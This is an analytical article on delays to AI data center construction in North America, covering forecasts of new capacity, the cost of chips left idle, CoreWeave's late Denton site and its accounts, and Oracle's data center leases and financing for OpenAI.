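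**Networking and testing.** To train a model, thousands of chips share one calculation and exchange results many times a second through a network of cables and switches. One bad cable can slow or stop the whole job. If each server breaks down once every three years, a cluster of 10,000 servers has about nine breakdowns a day. Engineers have to replace faulty parts and set up the software to keep running when another part fails. CoreWeave's one to two months of installation is a fair guide to how long this takes when all goes well. Musk's November warning included the words "working reliably", but he gave no figure for this step. It is the only step that companies cannot begin until the chips are in the building.

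### What forecasters expect to open

The forecasts for North America in 2027 fall into two groups. S&P Global Market Intelligence, quoted by Faisal, and the satellite-data firm SynMax, cited in Business Report, are in the lower group. The higher group includes IIR Energy, which tracks energy projects and is also cited in Business Report, and Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). *US Grid Constraints*, by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), also gives a SemiAnalysis figure for 2026.

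| Forecast | Area | Added in 2026 | Added in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, from Faisal | US and Canada | about 8 GW | about 20 GW |
| SynMax, from Business Report | US | not given | low 20s of GW |
| IIR Energy, from Business Report | US | not given | about 37 GW |
| Goldman Sachs | US | 13.6 GW | 36.3 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | US | 21 GW | not given |
| The estimate Musk cited, from Wallstreetcn | North America | not given | 17–23 GW |

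Even for 2026, the highest figure is more than two and a half times the lowest. Some of this gap must come from differences in definition. Forecasters can count only the power that reaches the servers or include the power for cooling, and they can count a site when its grid connection is live or when its servers are running. S&P Global's figures are net, so they subtract closures of old sites. Running an AI chip also takes more power than the chip's own rating, so 50 gigawatts of new data centers would hold somewhat less than 50 gigawatts of chips if that total includes cooling.

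SynMax's reasoning starts from the roughly 20 of IIR Energy's 37 gigawatts that had not begun land clearing on 4 August 2026. The median project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, so a site that started the next day would open in February 2028. That leaves about 17 gigawatts already under way, plus whatever the fastest builders can add.

Goldman Sachs describes its 36.3 gigawatts as scheduled, and says only about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year, and about 50% over two years, will open on time. Applying those rates would reduce the 36.3 gigawatts to between 18 and 22, close to SynMax's figure. But the bank also forecasts total American capacity of roughly 95 gigawatts at the end of 2027, which it could not reach unless all 36.3 gigawatts opened. The figure therefore probably already allows for delays, and Goldman Sachs belongs in the higher group. The country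 added 8.5 gigawatts in 2025, and a fourfold rise in two years would be extraordinary.

Surveys of late projects partly support the lower group. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes a February report in which the data company Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the world's data centers due in 2026 could be late, and that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* adds that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. Goldman Sachs's record is similar, with about 72% of data centers due within the next four quarters opening on time.

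Knuhtsen and colleagues think the claim about half of 2026 is badly wrong. Sightline counted about 5 gigawatts under construction, but they found more than that at the two largest hyperscalers alone. They think Sightline's list consists mostly of large, publicly announced projects, many by newcomers without financing or equipment on order. Over six months, they changed their own forecast of hyperscaler-built capacity in North America at the end of 2026 by only about 1%.

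Their objection is a good one when the question is idle chips. A project that was only ever announced has no chips to leave idle, so the relevant sites are those far enough along for someone to have ordered the hardware, and these are late less often. However, SemiAnalysis has a product to sell, and it has since found more delays itself. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that in November the firm added a delay to its forecast for 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity, which it had expected between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

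How many chips have to wait could depend largely on Musk's own company, SpaceX. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX now plans to add about 13 gigawatts in 2027 and had 3.6 gigawatts under construction in early November. If it added only half of what it plans, the shortfall would equal more than 40% of the 15 gigawatts.

### From gigawatts to dollars

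*CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), an entry in the research organization Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centers, puts the cost of one Texas site at $9.9 billion for 262 megawatts. That is about $38 billion a gigawatt, so 15 gigawatts would cost about $570 billion. Epoch AI works from satellite images and company disclosures. At every date listed, its cost figure for the site is almost exactly proportional to the power, so it probably applied a standard rate per megawatt instead of adding up actual bills.

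The chips at that site are Nvidia B200s, which will be old by 2027. For capacity built in 2027, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, use $50 billion a gigawatt. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* finds that about 66% of the hyperscalers' 2026 spending goes on equipment and 34% on facilities, where the split used to be even. Applying that split to both costs gives:

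| Cost of 15 gigawatts | Servers and networking | Buildings, power and cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At $38 billion a gigawatt | $375 billion | $195 billion | $570 billion |
| At $50 billion a gigawatt | $495 billion | $255 billion | $750 billion |

The $750 billion includes chips that would be on their way from the factory to a working site even without delays, so it is not the size of the cash shortage. Suppose a chip takes a month to reach its site inside a finished server, the buyer pays a month after that, and the server passes its tests a month later still. Factories that make 47.5 gigawatts of chips a year make about 4 gigawatts a month. On 31 December 2027, the 12 gigawatts made since the start of October could not be running even if every building were on time, and companies would not yet have paid for the 8 gigawatts made in November and December.

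Taken literally, Musk's figure includes all chips made in 2027 that are not running by the end of the year. On these assumptions, 12 of his 15 gigawatts are waiting no longer than normal and only 3 are late. At $33 billion a gigawatt, the equipment for those 3 gigawatts costs about $100 billion.

The arithmetic in Wallstreetcn's item leads to a much larger sum. Subtracting a year's new capacity from a year's new chips gives the *growth* in the number of chips waiting. If production grew by 45% in 2027, about 8 gigawatts of chips were already on their way at the start of the year. Adding the year's growth of 14.5 gigawatts brings the total to nearly 23 by the end, compared with the normal 12. The excess is about 11 gigawatts of equipment, all paid for, at about $360 billion.

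Musk's "hundreds of billions" therefore fits the subtraction better than it fits his own wording. The $360 billion overlaps with the $300 billion that a three-month delay ties up at the 2027 rate of spending, so adding them would count the same money twice. The $360 billion also builds up over the year, so companies would need only part of it by the summer. Late buildings could add as much as $17 billion a gigawatt if they lack only a transformer, and almost nothing if work has barely begun.

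### Reasons to expect a smaller number

The 45 to 50 gigawatts of chips may never exist, because it is not clear who would pay for them. At $33 billion a gigawatt, the equipment alone would cost $1.5 to $1.65 trillion. Morgan Stanley's spending forecast of $1.2 trillion for 2027 has to cover buildings as well, and at $50 billion a gigawatt that is enough for 24 gigawatts. Even the most pessimistic forecasts of new data centers include nearly enough capacity for that many chips. The spending forecasts may be too low, and SemiAnalysis thought in August that SpaceX, Amazon's cloud business and Google might each spend $300 to $500 billion in 2027. But the chip estimate is inconsistent with the usual spending forecasts, because it assumes more spending than they do.

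Chip forecasts have since fallen. EconoTimes reports that in November SemiAnalysis cut its estimate of Nvidia's 2027 computing revenue by 22% and its estimate of the power Nvidia's chips would draw by 14%. If the full 45 to 50 gigawatts fell by the same 14%, the gap would shrink from 14.5 gigawatts to about 8. SemiAnalysis attributed the cuts mainly to slower revenue growth at AI developers and scarcer financing, and less to late buildings. Because companies that cannot borrow do not order chips, scarce financing in late 2026 leaves fewer chips to stand idle in 2027.

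Companies can also send chips to another site, though little space is vacant. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that 1.4% of the 10.9 gigawatts in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, or about 150 megawatts. A hyperscaler with many sites has more choice, and can remove old servers to make room for new ones, but it loses what the old ones were earning. An older building without liquid cooling may not be able to take the new servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* says that Nvidia's next server system has slipped to 2028. This probably helps, because fewer of the servers arriving in 2027 should need a building designed around a new rack.

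Postponing deliveries, where the contracts allow it, would save AI companies cash but leave Musk's count unchanged, because he counted chips produced.

Temporary power looks like the most useful remedy. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* reports that SpaceX's gas plant at Southaven, Mississippi, grew from 27 turbines (about 495 megawatts) in February 2026 to 69 (more than 1,200 megawatts) in July. Other builders are following, and BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) notes that developers intend many of their on-site gas plants only as a stopgap until the grid connection arrives. The large turbine makers have long waiting lists, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found in June that newer suppliers of engines and fuel cells had made these waits far easier to get around than many had feared. On-site generation can save a site years of waiting for the grid, but it doesn't help a site whose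 chillers are late, which was Musk's original point in August.

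## CoreWeave's late data center in Denton, Texas

In the autumn of 2025, a year before Musk's warning, CoreWeave had billions of dollars' worth of equipment waiting for buildings that were not ready. The company told investors the value of this equipment and how much revenue it no longer expected that year, so the two measures of cash need can be compared using a real company's figures.

### A site that opened in stages

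Most press reports on the delay are about a former bitcoin mine in Denton, a small city north of Dallas. Its owner, Core Scientific, began converting it into an AI data center in late 2024, and CoreWeave rented about 260 megawatts there. Dow Jones' *CoreWeave’s Staggering Fall From Market Grace Highlights AI Bubble Fears* (2025) reports that CoreWeave planned to rent the chips at the site to OpenAI.

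People familiar with the project told Dow Jones that heavy rain and wind in the summer of 2025 stopped contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days, and that the completion date slipped by several months. Weather can't be the whole explanation, because Core Scientific had reported in February that it was postponing some of its construction for CoreWeave to make design changes that would improve the chips' performance. *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (Wang, 2025) also mentions an alleged transformer fire at Denton, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

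Epoch AI has pieced together how much of the site was running at each date:

| Date | Capacity running |
|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | 8 MW |
| End of December 2025 | 67 MW |
| Early March 2026 | 131 MW |
| Early July 2026 | 262 MW |
| End of May 2027 (projected) | 282 MW |

CoreWeave started up the first large group of chips in December 2025. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* summarizes a January 2026 report in The Information, which had seen CoreWeave's internal messages. The site had received only "a few racks" in November, but more than 16,000 GPUs were online by the end of December, over 2,000 of them switched on in a single day.

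In February 2026 CoreWeave told investors that it had cleared the delays sooner than expected. By then it had delivered more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to the affected customer, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). Only half of Denton was running at the time, though the other half may not have been due until later in the year. Seven buildings have been running since the summer of 2026, and an eighth, much smaller one should follow in 2027.

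CoreWeave also said it gets servers working within weeks of getting access to a building. It can only do that if it already has the servers or can get them almost immediately.

### The earnings call of 10 November 2025

On CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Michael Intrator said that an outside data center developer was behind schedule. When an analyst asked whether it was Core Scientific, he declined to say. Bisnow reported that several analysts and industry observers believed it was. Core Scientific's shareholders had voted down a takeover by CoreWeave less than two weeks before the call.

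Intrator also said that there was "plenty of power" but that the industry lacked powered shells.

Intrator was less clear about how many sites were late. He told one analyst that there had been a problem at "one data center", but when the next analyst asked, the finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, spoke of a single *provider*, which can have many sites. CoreWeave's shares fell 16% the next day. On television that day, Intrator made the same slip and corrected himself, according to CNBC's *CoreWeave CEO responds to data center delays as stock plunges*. The host, Jim Cramer, replied that there were delays at complexes in Texas, Oklahoma and North Carolina, all connected to Core Scientific. CoreWeave's figures for the delay therefore probably cover more than Denton, but nobody outside the company can say how much more.

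*CoreWeave's earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue* (Gerut, 2025) gives both the old and the new forecasts. The results come from the accounts CoreWeave (2026) published in February and from its call the same day.

| For 2025 | Old forecast | Forecast of 10 November | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.15–5.35 billion | $5.05–5.15 billion | $5.13 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $20–23 billion | $12–14 billion | $14.9 billion |

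Revenue ended up just below the bottom of the old range, while capital expenditure missed its old range by more than $5 billion.

### Why capital expenditure fell while equipment piled up

CoreWeave saved little or no money when it cut its forecast of capital expenditure by 40%, because it counts equipment as capital expenditure only once the equipment is in service. Until then, the cost stays in construction in progress. A server that arrives in September and is paid for in October adds nothing to that year's reported capital expenditure if the building doesn't open until January.

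In the third quarter, CoreWeave reported capital expenditure of $1.9 billion, less than it had expected. Construction in progress rose by $2.8 billion to $6.9 billion, which Agrawal called "a direct result" of the delay. He expected most of the cut in the full-year forecast to appear as a further rise in construction in progress.

The cash-flow statement that CoreWeave (2025) published on the day of the call shows that the company spent $3.3 billion in cash on equipment in the third quarter, more than the $3.0 billion it spent in the first half of the year. According to a footnote, the first-half figure excludes $890 million of equipment that the manufacturers had financed, because no cash had changed hands.

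Adding reported capital expenditure to the rise in construction in progress gives the total cost of the equipment CoreWeave took on in a quarter, and subtracting the cash it paid shows how much was on credit:

| | Third quarter 2025 | Fourth quarter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported capital expenditure | $1.9 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Rise in construction in progress | $2.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
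| New equipment in total | $4.7 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Cash paid for equipment | $3.3 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Not paid for in cash | $1.4 billion | $6.6 billion |

So reported capital expenditure was well below the cash leaving the company in the third quarter and twice the cash leaving it in the fourth. Capital expenditure was a poor measure of the company's need for cash in both quarters.

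The balance sheet supports the last line of the table. In the fourth quarter, CoreWeave's unpaid bills and accrued liabilities rose by about $3.1 billion. Its debt rose by $7.3 billion, although it borrowed only $3.9 billion in cash after repayments. The other $3.4 billion or so of debt presumably came from suppliers financing equipment. Adding that to the $3.1 billion gives $6.5 billion, close to the $6.6 billion in the table.

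This is quite unlike Microsoft's cut a year later, when suppliers failed to deliver capacity and Microsoft kept the money. CoreWeave had taken delivery.

### $2.8 billion of idle equipment and $150 million of revenue

The midpoint of CoreWeave's revenue forecast fell by $150 million, from $5.25 billion to $5.10 billion. The dollar increase in idle equipment was nearly 19 times as large.

Most of the difference arises because lost revenue builds up month by month. If working capacity earns 30% of its cost a year, $2.8 billion of equipment earns $70 million a month and would earn $150 million in a little over two months. The two figures are therefore roughly consistent with a delay of a few months.

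The comparison is still rough because the $2.8 billion built up between July and September, while nearly all the lost revenue belonged to the last three months of the year. CoreWeave also beat analysts' third-quarter revenue expectations. If it beat its own plan too, the $150 million cut understates the revenue it expected to lose in the fourth quarter.

Many of CoreWeave's customers pay part of the price in advance, before CoreWeave counts it as revenue, and its deferred revenue rose by about $660 million in the third quarter. If some of those payments fall due only on delivery, a late site could delay more cash than revenue, but CoreWeave does not publish the payment terms.

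The $2.8 billion is an even looser measure of the cash CoreWeave had paid. At the end of the third quarter, at least $1.4 billion of the equipment it had taken on that quarter was still unpaid or on credit from suppliers. If all of that equipment was idle, CoreWeave had paid for only half of the $2.8 billion, and even less if some of the quarter's cash went toward older bills.

Agrawal's phrase "a direct result" is probably also too strong, because fast growth raises the figure even without delays. Construction in progress rose by another $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter, to $9.4 billion, while CoreWeave was clearing the delay and putting a record amount of equipment into service. If ordinary growth can add $2.5 billion in a quarter, much of the earlier $2.8 billion increase may have been ordinary growth too. CoreWeave's own forecast of construction in progress for the end of September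 would settle this, but the company has not published it.

CoreWeave's loans suggest that the larger of the two measures was closer to its real need for cash. Most of its long-term debt is delayed-draw loans, which lenders pay out only as data centers start running. When a data center is late, the loan money is late too, and CoreWeave has to pay for the chips with other funds.

In the event it had plenty of other money. Operations brought in $1.7 billion in the third quarter, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion more than it repaid, and its cash (including restricted cash) rose by about $900 million. In the fourth quarter it raised another $2.6 billion from convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares, and enlarged its revolving credit line to $2.5 billion. None of this looks like a company scrambling to pay a bill. The delay raised the amount of outside money that CoreWeave needed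 by more than $150 million and probably by a good deal less than $2.8 billion, at a time when lenders and suppliers were willing to provide it. (CoreWeave's debts and prepayments in 2026, when credit was tighter, are a different story.)

Adjusted operating income for the quarter was higher than CoreWeave had expected, partly because its costs were lower while it waited for its landlords to finish buildings. CoreWeave presumably pays no rent until a space is ready to use, even under its take-or-pay leases with Core Scientific. The capital expenditure figure also got smaller, although the cash bill for equipment jumped in the same quarter.

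### The customer agreed to wait

The affected customer accepted later delivery and agreed to a later end date for the contract. CoreWeave would therefore supply the same capacity for the same number of months and collect the same total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a customer owes $100 million a month for five years and the start slips by three months. If the contract's end date is fixed, the cloud company loses $300 million. If the contract is extended by three months, the company still collects the full $6 billion, but in effect the first $300 million arrives five years later than planned. CoreWeave was paying 9% on bonds it sold in July 2025. At that rate, waiting five years for $300 million costs about $105 million in today's money, so the extension avoids roughly two-thirds of the loss.

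Extending the contract's end date from 2030 to 2031 does not replace the $300 million the cloud company is missing in the first three months. In the short run, an extension probably helps with cash mainly by keeping the contract's full value intact, which may make a lender more willing to cover the gap. The chips will also be three months older when the contract ends, so the company will have less time to rent them to anyone else.

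CoreWeave presented the extension as a sign of the customer's confidence. It may have reflected confidence, but the customer also had little choice because every other supplier was short of capacity. According to iTiger's *US AI Data Center Narrative Shifts*, Microsoft, an earlier customer at Denton, scaled back contracts with CoreWeave in early 2025 because of delays there, and OpenAI later signed a $12 billion deal to lease servers at the site. Demand was strong enough for CoreWeave to find a replacement customer. In a weaker market, a customer whose supplier is late has a good excuse to leave or ask for a lower price.

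An extension also passes some of the delay on to the customer. If OpenAI planned to use the chips to serve paying users, the extension did not replace the revenue those users would have brought in during the delay.

### Whether more sites make delays matter less

Intrator told analysts that delays would matter less as CoreWeave grew. When a company with 590 megawatts running is waiting for another 200 or 300, a late site is visible in its financial results. Once CoreWeave has built out the 2,900 megawatts it had under contract, he said, a 100-megawatt site that is a week or two late will not have a material impact.

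His arithmetic is correct, but his example is very mild. Delaying 100 megawatts by half a month loses 50 megawatt-months of capacity. If Denton's 260 megawatts were three months late on average, the loss was 780 megawatt-months. Denton accounts for 9% of even the 2,900-megawatt total.

Having more sites also does less than it seems to. Suppose each site has one chance in four of opening three months late. A company with four equal sites should expect a quarter of its capacity to be late, and so should a company with 41, which is how many CoreWeave had according to a correction in the call's transcript. The average doesn't change. What falls is the uncertainty around it. If the delays are independent, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of the late share is:

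*√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ number of sites)*

That is about 22 percentage points for four sites and 7 for 41. With more sites, CoreWeave can forecast its revenue more accurately and hold a smaller reserve against bad luck. But a quarter of its new equipment is still waiting, and if the company is ten times as big, that equipment costs ten times as much.

Intrator said that each site was independent of the others, but on the same call he described the delays as a "systemic problem" for the whole industry. These statements are hard to reconcile. Rain in Denton doesn't delay a site in Pennsylvania, so having many sites limits the harm from bad weather. But it does little to protect against a design change that a landlord makes at several sites at once, or a nationwide shortage of transformers or electricians.

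Even a modest link between sites undoes most of the benefit. If *r* is the correlation between any two sites' delays (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are always late together), the standard deviation becomes:

*√(0.25 × 0.75 × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r])*, where *n* is the number of sites

With 41 sites and a correlation of only 0.2, it is about 20 percentage points, almost as high as for four independent sites. Adding hundreds more sites would barely reduce it. The 0.2 is a guess, but the events of 2025 suggest that the true correlation is not zero. CoreWeave had leased about 590 of its 2,900 contracted megawatts from Core Scientific, and if Cramer was right, Core Scientific was late in three states. In early 2026, Core Scientific said it had energized about 350 of the 590 megawatts and would deliver the rest by early 2027, so CoreWeave was still waiting for about 240.

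CoreWeave's fast growth also weakens the argument, because new sites will become small relative to the existing business only if that growth slows. The company started the last quarter of 2025 with 590 megawatts running, added about 260 during the quarter, and then planned to double its capacity during 2026. Intrator repeated the argument in February, again as something that would become true as the company got larger.

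The argument is also about one company's results, whereas Musk was writing about the industry. Across hundreds of sites, independent delays already average out, so the average delay determines how much money is tied up. A shortage that delays every site by another month raises that average, and spreading the same spending over more sites doesn't lower it.

CoreWeave has also responded by building some data centers itself, which makes it less dependent on any one landlord. It has committed up to $6 billion to a site in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, that will start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 300. Building its own sites gives the company more control over the schedule and earlier warning of problems. But when a landlord's building is late, much of the money tied up in the structure and its cooling is the landlord's. When CoreWeave builds the site, it has to raise that money as well.

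## Oracle's data centers for OpenAI

Oracle, best known for database software, has agreed to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing capacity over about five years. It rents most of the buildings from developers, so the developer, Oracle and OpenAI each have to find money for a site at different times.

### Who has paid at each stage

A developer buys the land, borrows most of the construction cost and puts up the building. Oracle leases the building and buys the servers. OpenAI pays Oracle for the capacity once Oracle delivers it. The table uses invented dates for a one-gigawatt site. The site costs $17 billion for buildings, power and cooling and $33 billion for servers, the same as in the estimates for idle chips.

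| Month | What happens | Who has paid by then | Who is short of cash if the site gets stuck here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Oracle signs the lease and the developer borrows | the developer, for land and deposits | the developer |
| 1 to 18 | Construction | the developer, up to $17 billion | the developer, unless the lease makes Oracle cover its interest |
| 18 | Oracle takes over the building and rent begins | the developer, plus Oracle's first rent | Oracle |
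| 19 | Servers arrive | Oracle, another $33 billion | Oracle, unless OpenAI paid in advance |
| 20 | OpenAI accepts the capacity | as above | OpenAI, if its own customers are slow to arrive |
| 22 | OpenAI's first payment arrives | OpenAI, for one month | nobody, if OpenAI pays on time |

Oracle has worked hard to shorten customer acceptance, the step between months 19 and 20, when the most money is tied up. Dafinchi's *ORCL (2026 - Q1)*, a summary of Oracle's September 2025 call with analysts, says that a customer accepted one giant data hall a week after Oracle took ownership of the equipment, compared with the typical couple of months. By September 2026, acceptance at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, took only 24 hours, according to the call transcript published by Wallstreetcn. These are the company's own best cases. Outside manufacturers build most of Oracle's cloud hardware, and the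 one-week figure excludes any time the equipment spent in their warehouses before Oracle took ownership.

At the end of August 2026, Oracle had committed $288 billion to leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap*. Nine months earlier, the figure was $248 billion. An Oracle filing from that time, quoted by TechRadar, gave lease terms of 15 to 19 years and start dates running into the fiscal year ending in May 2028. At an average term of 17 years, $288 billion comes to about $17 billion of rent a year once every lease has started.

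These leases do not appear on Oracle's balance sheet because they are not yet in effect. Where rent starts only when the building is handed over, the developer has to pay the interest on its construction loans during any delay. Oracle's largest site has a different arrangement.

### Which sites are late

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of shortages of labor and materials. Oracle denied this, saying that there were no delays at any site needed to meet its contractual commitments and that all milestones were on track. Both accounts could be true, since a site can fall behind an internal schedule and still meet its contractual deadline.

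Progress at the sites has varied widely since then. The planned dates for the first, second and fourth sites below come from their developers' announcements (Crusoe for Abilene, Vantage for the other two).

| Site | Planned | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | power to all eight buildings by mid-2026 | six buildings delivered by 10 September |
| Shackleford County, Texas | first building in the second half of 2026 | first servers due to reach customers by the end of November |
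| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | first phase in the first half of 2027, full site in 2028 | no gas supply before February 2027, probably later |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 2028 | Oracle still arranging grid power with the state regulator |

Oracle's Abilene site is a little late but working. The six buildings hold 618 megawatts, or 75% of the site's capacity, and Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs there in a single quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. Oracle is managing to open data centers, since it delivered 850 megawatts across all its sites between the end of May and early September, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter.

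Project Jupiter is in much more trouble. Oracle plans to power the 2.45-gigawatt site with natural gas fuel cells, and the pipeline that would supply them has to cross a small piece of state land. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state has refused the route twice and that the pipeline company has moved the opening from August 2026 to February 2027. An analyst at the consultancy Energy Aspects, quoted in *甲骨文一度跌5%，“星际之门”关键AI数据中心配套天然气管道延期* (杨), thinks the second half of 2027 is the earliest realistic date and that the pipeline could be canceled. SemiAnalysis had already estimated in July that the site could be one or two years late, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews.

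Oracle's statements about the site are hard to reconcile. In May it told federal energy regulators that any delay to the pipeline would endanger the project's goals. When the pipeline was delayed in August, a spokesperson said that Jupiter was still on schedule. On 10 September, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told analysts that construction was going well. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a clause excusing a company from its obligations when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting them.

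Magouyrk also said that Oracle does not depend on any single site, and that large sites open in stages, so one delay won't cause a shortfall in any single quarter. CoreWeave's chief executive made much the same argument about his company. The argument is reasonable for Oracle's revenue in the fiscal year to May 2027, because the company's forecast includes nothing from New Mexico or Wisconsin. It is weaker for the OpenAI contract, which covers roughly 4.5 gigawatts, because Jupiter alone would supply more than half of that capacity.

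### Who pays for the wait in New Mexico

Rao (2026) writes in *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* that Oracle may want to delay its lease payments because officials have held up the permits needed to power the site. Oracle did not send the force majeure notice to get out of the lease. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, also ties the notice to the energy delays.

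The notice may save Oracle less than it hopes. People familiar with the contract told the Financial Times that Oracle bears the risk of late power and the investors do not, according to Wallstreetcn. If the first phase has no power by its deadline in the first half of 2027, Oracle must pay "carrying costs" in place of rent for up to three years. These cover the interest owed to the project's lenders and a certain return to the Blue Owl fund that owns a share of it. (Blue Owl, an investment firm, also owns the developer, Stack Infrastructure.)

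The reports don't include an estimate of how much this would cost. If the developer has borrowed $20 billion at 7% (both figures are invented for illustration), the interest is $1.4 billion a year, and Oracle could pay $4.2 billion over three years before any servers run.

The missing revenue is much larger. A contract worth $60 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts brings in about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, or 27% of what a gigawatt costs to build and equip. If all of Jupiter opened a year late, about $33 billion of OpenAI's payments would arrive a year later than planned.

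But at $33 billion a gigawatt, the servers for Jupiter cost about $80 billion. If Oracle can postpone the orders or send the servers to other sites, the delay reduces the cash it needs in the short run, even after the carrying costs. Jupiter is a poor example of what Musk was warning about, because the trouble came before the largest payment.

The harm to Oracle in 2027 may come through its lenders instead. Before the notice became public, loans to the project had already fallen to prices that suggest financial stress, so Oracle's developers may have to pay more to borrow for the next site.

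### Oracle's cash and its order book

Oracle (2026) published results in September for the three months to the end of August. The lease figure comes from EconoTimes.

| | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $28.5 billion |
| Cash from operations | $23.1 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$5.4 billion |
| Free cash flow without $11.4 billion of large customer prepayments | −$16.8 billion |
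| Cash raised by selling new shares | $19.9 billion |
| Debt on 31 August | $125.3 billion |
| Cash on 31 August | $36.4 billion |
| Leases not yet begun | $288 billion |
| Contracted future revenue | $664 billion |

Oracle's cash rose during the quarter only because customers paid early and investors bought new shares. It expects capital expenditure of $90 to $95 billion for the full fiscal year and plans to pay no more than $70 billion of that from its own funds.

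Oracle's contracted future revenue, which accountants call remaining performance obligations, is more than five times its debt, but Oracle must deliver what it has sold before it earns that revenue. It expects to record about 13% of the total, or $86 billion, as revenue within twelve months, and about half within three years. Unless a customer has agreed to pay in advance, it owes nothing for a site until the site works, so Oracle cannot use the contracted revenue to pay server makers in the meantime.

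When a customer pays in advance, the supplier gets the cash before delivery and receives no more for that part of its order book. Oracle will record the $11.4 billion in prepayments as revenue over the coming years without receiving new cash. Accountants treat such prepayments as partly a loan from the customer.

Oracle's order book grew by $209 billion, or 46%, in a year, but in July the rating agency S&P cut the company's credit rating to one notch above junk. By 19 October, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default for five years cost about $295,000 a year. A big order book helps a company borrow because lenders can see where the repayments should come from. But lenders evidently also look at how much Oracle has to build before it can collect, which increases with its orders.

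Finance chief Hilary Maxson says each project produces plenty of cash soon after it starts. Maxson told analysts that nearly 100% of a project's earnings after tax, before interest and depreciation, then turn into free cash flow. That is plausible for a finished site, since most of the spending is over. But the figure is little guide to the months before, when Oracle has to find the money for the servers.

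Oracle still has some money to raise. In June it planned to raise about $40 billion during the fiscal year to May 2027, and the share sale presumably makes up half of that. It had also told investors that it did not expect to issue more bonds in 2026 after its February sale. It may therefore sell more bonds in early 2027, when many other companies will also be short of cash if Musk is right.

### Chips that customers bring or suppliers rent out

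Oracle limits its borrowing mainly by having somebody else pay for the chips. It described two ways of doing this on its *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call* in December 2025. A customer can buy chips and have Oracle install them, or a supplier can rent chips to Oracle instead of selling them. Oracle said both arrangements let it "synchronize our payments with our receipts" and borrow much less than most analysts assumed.

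By March 2026, it had become normal for customers to fund or supply the hardware for Oracle's new business. For most of the equipment in the large AI contracts Oracle signed that winter, customers would either prepay so that Oracle could buy the GPUs or buy the GPUs themselves. In June, Oracle said that prepaid and customer-supplied hardware totaled $75 billion. It signed more than $30 billion of further AI contracts over the summer and said that they would not increase the amount of capital it planned to raise.

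The arrangements work for Oracle. An example with invented figures can show how they affect everyone else. Somebody must pay for $6 billion of servers on 1 January, for a site that is due to open on 1 July.

| Arrangement | Oracle waits for | OpenAI waits for | Chip supplier waits for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle buys the chips | $6 billion | nothing | nothing | $6 billion |
| OpenAI prepays Oracle, which buys them | nothing | $6 billion | nothing | $6 billion |
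| OpenAI buys them and brings them | nothing | $6 billion | nothing | $6 billion |
| The supplier rents them to Oracle | nothing | nothing | $6 billion | $6 billion |

In every row, opening the site three months late ties up $6 billion for nine months instead of six. Which company has to provide that money depends on the contract. In the last row, Oracle gains only if its rent starts when the site opens.

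The choice still matters because some companies can wait more easily than others. A chip maker with a high profit margin spends far less than $6 billion to make $6 billion worth of chips, so it may be able to rent them out without borrowing. The AI companies would then need less outside money, but the chip maker would go without the $6 billion it could have collected in January by selling the chips. OpenAI, by contrast, depends on investors, so moving the bill from Oracle to OpenAI may make the money harder to raise.

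Magouyrk told analysts to separate what Oracle spends directly from how fast its business can grow. That is sound advice for Oracle, but growth across the industry still requires spending, because somebody has to buy every chip. Adding up the capital expenditure of listed companies will miss some of that spending, since chips that OpenAI buys appear in the accounts of a private company.

### Whether OpenAI can pay on time

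OpenAI said in March 2026 that its revenue was about $2 billion a month and that investors had committed $122 billion in its latest funding round. At full delivery, the Oracle contract alone would cost OpenAI $60 billion a year, two and a half times its annual revenue at that rate. The whole funding round would cover about two years of those payments. OpenAI's sales have been growing fast, but it has also promised large sums to Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, and some of the investors' money was to arrive in installments or only if certain conditions were met.

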